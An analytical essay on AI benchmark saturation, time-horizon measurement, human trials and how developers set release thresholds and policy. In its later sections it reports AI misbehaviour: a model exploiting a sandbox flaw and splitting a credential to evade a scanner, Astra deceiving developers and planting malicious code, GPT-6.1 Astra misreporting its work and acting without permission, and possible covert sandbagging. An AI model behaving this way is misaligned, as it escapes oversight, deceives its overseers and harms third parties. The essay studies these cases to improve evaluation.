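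CoBench is less convincing as a ranking. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, but Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have lost points by running shorter investigations, which is plausible. But a developer who looks for such explanations only when a new model does worse than expected will favour its new models.

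The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and counts how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. A test can barely rank agents when scores are that low. On 200 projects, for example, 2.5% is five successes, and an agent with three could be just as good.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Scores had risen from the floor of the index to the middle of its range in 13 months. Even with 200 projects, a 20-point gap would be more than four standard errors, so Fable's lead is very unlikely to be noise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out this gain as important and notes that some other benchmarks show little improvement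 over Opus 5.5.

Opus 5.5 still scores higher on two tests of professional work in which a judge compares finished documents. Both results could be right if Fable succeeds at more of the difficult projects while Opus produces documents that judges prefer. Which result matters more to buyers depends on the kind of work they need done.

### Measuring time and cost

Two models may get the same score with very different amounts of work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on coding tasks at roughly half the cost per task. Recording costs takes little extra effort, and buyers can use the result directly. But cost is an unreliable measure of ability, because a company can change its prices without changing the model.

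Time limits can also make a model look less able than it is, because a model on a busy server gets fewer attempts. Lee and Brumley report that the number of turns models completed under ExploitGym's two-hour limit varied about eightfold. ExploitBench therefore limits turns instead, although the amount of reasoning in a turn can also vary widely.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They timed people with relevant expertise, then gave the same tasks to models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

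The calculation fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item curve again, with the logarithm of human time in place of estimated difficulty. If β is 0.6 and the horizon is 4 hours, the model completes about 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks.

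METR (2026) explains that a time horizon measures the amount of human work a model can replace with 50% reliability, and that models usually finish this work much faster than people do. People often misread the horizon as the length of time an AI system can work alone. A model with a four-hour horizon also fails half of the tasks that take people four hours.

### The longest horizons the tasks can measure

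A time horizon well beyond a test's longest tasks is an extrapolation. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said its error bars had usually been about a factor of two in each direction but were widening as its tasks began to saturate. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

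Most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). With β still at 0.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete 80% of eight-hour tasks, and one with an 80-hour horizon would complete 88%. On 14 such tasks, the difference would be about one success. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar problem at an earlier stage of the project, when only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most and one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Many of the tasks were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, and developers could also train on similar ones.

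METR responded with Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. A November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week.

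The human times are uncertain, especially for long tasks that few people have attempted. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that an error in those times as large as the normal variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than the horizon of any one model. The trend might be less reliable if METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the available data can't rule out.

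Equal ratios of time don't always mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase.

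Human time is also a poor measure of difficulty for some kinds of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. Extra hours wouldn't necessarily help a person who lacked the judgement to do this well. The task shows that current models fall short, but it can't rank them if they all score zero.

### Running trials with people

The most expensive option is to measure what people achieve with the model's help. This suits questions about misuse or productivity, for which the model's own score is only indirect evidence. A cheaper, related option is to measure how many hours expert red-teamers need to find a successful attack.

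A trial needs a comparison group without the model and enough participants. If the model raises performance by half a standard deviation, detecting this at the usual levels of significance and power takes about 63 people in each group. At 16 hours each, that is about 2,000 hours of work. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two models takes about 390 people per group and more than 12,000 hours. Trials are therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a model helps at all, but using them to rank good models takes a great deal of participants' time.

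The biology tabletop exercise was far smaller, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, that result would occur by chance one time in ten, so no ranking of the five teams could have established a difference at the 5% level. Every team also used the model, so the exercise could not test the participants' informed opinion that the task would have been impossible without it.

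The organisers took the graders' difficulty in telling the two kinds of team apart as a sign that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. The plans may instead have differed in ways the graders couldn't see on paper. For example, specialists noticed that several resistance genes acting on connected pathways could involve a trade-off, which the model had not flagged. Human graders, like tests, can rank work reliably only up to a certain level of quality, and good plans may exceed that level.

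To check whether the teams are close in quality or the graders are missing real differences, the organisers could add a few plans whose quality they already know, including one that looks excellent but contains a serious error only a specialist would notice. If the graders rank these plans correctly but still can't separate the teams, the teams' plans are probably close in quality. If they miss the error, the exercise needs better graders or a practical test of the plans. Two graders should also score every plan independently, because their disagreement shows how small a difference they can detect.

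A trial with one group can't establish what another group could do, because the choice of participants affects the result as much as the choice of model. In Anthropic's red-teaming for Mythos 5.1, experts rated the scenarios they developed with the model as largely feasible. When the company's science fellows tried a similar exercise, reviewers rated their plans as only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

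Testing models on an organisation's own work is cheaper than a controlled trial and may be enough to decide whether to use them there. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Better models could still score higher on this test, but a single standard that all six miss doesn't show which of them came closest.

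## Setting release thresholds when the test no longer discriminates

Building a replacement test can take longer than building the next model, so developers often have to make release decisions using a test that can barely distinguish between competent models. A release threshold specifies in advance what the developer will do at each score. It keeps the developer from interpreting a new model's result too favorably only if the developer writes it before seeing that result and includes a plan for when the test can no longer rank competent models.

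### Writing a threshold

1. Name the decision that the score will settle.
2. State the test's valid range and the evidence for it.
3. Place the cut inside that range, below the danger line by a margin for chance error and for weak elicitation (failing to bring out everything the model can do).
4. Say what score retires the test.
5. Say what happens from then until a replacement exists.

In a hypothetical example, a developer called Quillon must decide whether to offer its model's hacking features to all customers or only to vetted security firms. Its test has 200 tasks in which the model tries to break into simulated company networks, and a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The threshold should specify the number of attempts because success rates depend on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends fixing that number in advance.

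Quillon set the test's valid range at 10% to 80% by comparing the test with a slower exercise, in which volunteers with no hacking experience spend a week using each model to attack a realistic network. Within that range, models that score at least 10 points apart on the test nearly always finish in the same order in the exercise. Above 80% they don't, partly because 12 of the test's 200 tasks are faulty.

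The volunteers first succeeded with a model that scored 50% after months of work on its tools and prompts, so Quillon puts the danger line there. The test before a release lasts only two weeks, and further work raised the scores of five earlier models by 3 to 8 points. Quillon therefore subtracts the full 8, which leaves 42%. On 200 tasks, a score of 42% has a standard error of 3.5 points. Quillon subtracts another 1.645 × 3.5 = 5.7 points so that a model at that level has only a 5% chance of passing by luck. This puts the release threshold at 36%, or 72 tasks.

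| Tasks solved | What Quillon does |
|---|---|
| 72 or fewer | releases the model normally |
| 73 to 159 | limits the hacking features to vetted firms, unless the volunteers' exercise clears the model |
| 160 or more | limits them, retires the test and starts the interim rules |

Quillon restricts a model that solves 88 tasks, a score of 44%, because 8 more points would put it over the danger line of 50%. The margins also lead Quillon to restrict harmless models. It would restrict a model with a true score of 36% about 47% of the time, although even 8 more points would leave that model well below the line. Using 800 tasks of the same kind would halve the margin for chance error and raise the cutoff to 39%.

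The 5% understates the overall risk. If the new model resembles the earlier five, there is a one-in-six chance that further work would raise its score by more than the largest gain so far. The 8 points also come from models that were presumably trying, so a margin based on them does not cover deliberate underperformance. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6 Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

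Quillon retires the test at 160 tasks, or 80%, because above that score the test can't show whether a new model is more capable than the one Quillon's safeguards were built for. The best score has been rising by 4 points a month and a new test takes five months to build, so work on the replacement starts when any company's model reaches 60%. Quillon also retires the test, at any score, if the tasks leak or if two models in a row exceed the cut but turn out not to help the volunteers. Ulurmak and Kurban stress that no single raw score marks saturation on every test, so the 80% applies only to this one.

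Until the replacement test is ready, Quillon gives only vetted firms access to the hacking features of any new model. It also retests the safeguards for each model and repeats the volunteers' exercise. These rules expire after six months, because without an end date a company has little reason to pay for the replacement. If the new test still isn't ready by then, Quillon releases no stronger model.

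### Two ways to misread a pass

A model can pass an easy safety test and still be unsafe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's release tests had not captured. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one kept trying. OpenAI had told it to post some results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the submission. In another case, a scanner blocked a login credential, so the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later.

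A test that caught every fault in earlier models could easily miss faults that appear only when a model persists at a task, because the earlier models gave up too soon to show them. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. It concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

GPT-6 Astra, a second example, never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's staged hacking test. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported later that month that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in the institute's own simulations. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so the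 rate may differ in real use, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The two results are compatible because a model that doesn't attack in one kind of situation can still attack in another.

The opposite error is to treat a pass on an easy danger test as proof of danger. A pass is weak evidence if harmless models pass too, and the answers may have been in the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company was worried about contamination, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both, and chained those in the browser to run commands on the host computer.

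OpenAI then declared that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One definition of that level is developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The expert work comes much closer to that definition than a perfect score on old flaws does. Generalizing from a browser and an operating system to "many" systems is still an inference, though it seems reasonable.

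### The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas of alignment (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

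In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Its persistence probably helped it on tests of ability and hurt it on tests of conduct. On a saturated conduct test, it would have tied with its predecessor. The tests OpenAI used still had room for a more capable model to score worse, and the company delayed the release because of the result, at some commercial cost.

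The public knows which two areas changed and in which direction, but *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the Journal's report did not name the two evaluations. Without the scores, the number of cases and the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the decision against the model followed a rule written in advance or a judgement made afterwards.

Those details matter most for a near miss. If the threshold had allowed up to 20 failures in 1,000 cases, a model with a true failure rate of exactly 2% would fail the test about 44% of the time. If the developer ran the test up to three times on fresh cases and accepted any pass, the same model would pass about 91% of the time. Published results therefore need to include the number of attempts.

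Jackson reports that OpenAI will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If OpenAI trained Astra on the cases its predecessor failed, passing those cases would be weak evidence of improvement, and passing new cases of the same two kinds would be much stronger evidence.

### Four answers to an exhausted test

Developers and their critics have proposed four main ways to decide whether to release a system when a test can no longer rank competent systems. Developers can combine them, and OpenAI has used some form of each within the past year.

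The most cautious option is to assume that the model has crossed the threshold and apply the matching safeguards. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. The argument for this approach is that definitive evidence may arrive only after the harm, while unnecessary safeguards can be removed later. The main objection is that safeguards restrict legitimate users because of a danger that may not exist. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder defensive security work more than it ultimately intends. It responds by giving defenders wider access through a separate programme, Daybreak Blue.

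That reply is fairly good, but a developer at the top level has no stricter tier left to assume. Less than nine months after Coulton's report, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the next and highest level.

Anthropic's recent decisions rely more on using judgement to weigh many kinds of evidence, including expert ratings, staff experience and trends across benchmarks. The case for this is that every test has gaps, and different kinds of evidence are unlikely to share the same ones. Cotra objects that shared safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. A company can also give more weight to whatever favours release. The best reply is to publish the evidence and state beforehand which findings would block a release regardless of the other results. A useful precaution from Ulurmak and Kurban is to report ability, behaviour under attack and governance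 separately, because a single safety score would let strength in one hide weakness in another.

A developer can also argue that the model's safeguards are good enough, instead of arguing that the model is incapable. OpenAI released Astra on this basis. Its case had to cover two routes to harm: people misusing the model and the model taking unauthorised actions. In tests of attempts to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and monitoring are meant to catch what gets past the refusals.

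The main objection is that tests of safeguards also stop discriminating, and that the layers may fail together. In those tests, 8.5% of requests got past Astra's refusals. If a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests, independently of the model's failures, about 0.4% get past both. If its misses all fall among the requests the model fails to refuse, 5% do. Attackers will look for requests that get past both. Defenders of the approach reply that safeguards don't have to be perfect if the company can detect and stop a breach quickly. This argument is stronger for fraud, where one success does limited damage, than for a biological weapon.

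The formal version of this argument is a safety case, used in aviation and nuclear power to make a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

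Public standards and outside assessors would take part of the decision away from the developer. Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right about GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have made the decision itself, because every developer has a financial incentive to release its best model and some competitors may be less careful. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release.

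Outsiders have to use the same tests, which no longer discriminate between systems. Cotra, who favours industry-wide standards in the long run, thinks that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra would instead have companies and outside investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists with less to gain from speed could join the argument, and readers could judge whether the investigators had done their job well. The institute's results on Astra support this, since an outside team with a different test found a problem that OpenAI's staged test had not revealed.

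Access for outsiders is growing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will work inside the company, and sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But assessors still lack a written standard to apply. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to prove their safeguards at a series of shared capability thresholds, though it has left open where the thresholds lie and how to pass them.

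OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to find those thresholds. Perplexity can keep improving after scores on question-and-answer tests reach their ceilings, so it might show that a new model is stronger when other scores tie, though it would not show what the model could do with that strength.

### What the EU code asks for

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the writing of the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

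Its rules resemble the first half of the procedure above. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that developers must compare each serious risk with tiers they have set in advance, then add a safety margin for gaps in their tests and for people getting around the safeguards. They must also consider outside developments, such as new methods that could make models more capable. Quillon's 8 points for weak elicitation would be part of the safety margin.

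The parts of the code that allow comparisons between models are more vulnerable to tests that can no longer rank them. Developers normally need independent outside evaluators, but can claim an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. According to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that judgement depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers are also exempt from publishing summaries of their safety reports for "similarly safe or safer" models.

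On a saturated benchmark, nearly all strong models score about the same. Even on a benchmark that can still separate models, a tie is weak evidence that two models are similar. If two models both score 60% on separate samples of 200 items, the 95% interval for the gap reaches almost 10 points in either direction. A developer who wants the exemption should have to show that any increase in danger from the new model is within a stated limit, using a test that can detect an increase of that size. Finding no significant difference is a much easier standard to meet, especially with a small test.

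Small declines in safety can also add up if each new model becomes the reference for the next. Suppose the failure rate on a 1,000-case safety test rises from 2% to 3%, 4%, 5% and then 6% over four releases. No single step is statistically significant, but the total rise is more than four standard errors. Comparing every model with a fixed reference would reveal the increase.

### US guidance and the classified tests

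The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on measurement but not on release. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on the draft AI 800-2, which aims to make benchmark results more valid, transparent and reproducible. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary. It also presents research on the reliability of AI agents, which is relevant to any threshold based on a single run.

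A companion document, AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), is more directly useful for setting a threshold. It uses statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate how difficult each item is. Applied to 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, these methods in many cases measure uncertainty more precisely than current ones do. A developer could use the results to find a test's valid range and set the margin for chance error, but would need another basis for choosing the score that indicates danger.

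Other guidance has similar limits. ANSI (2026), the American standards body, reports that in August NIST proposed a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments. A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover interpreting results, red-team tests or most of the problems specific to testing agents. A developer with a saturated test most needs help in those areas.

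The US testing framework might fill that gap, but the public can't check whether it does. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, though Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. By July, leading models had already outgrown the public hacking tests. Constantin reported that month that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking these models. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

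Publishing the test items could help attackers and would let developers train on them. But the government could keep the items secret and still publish each test's valid range, its margins of error and the score at which the test will be retired. Developers and outside scientists could then judge whether each test can still distinguish between the models it is used on.
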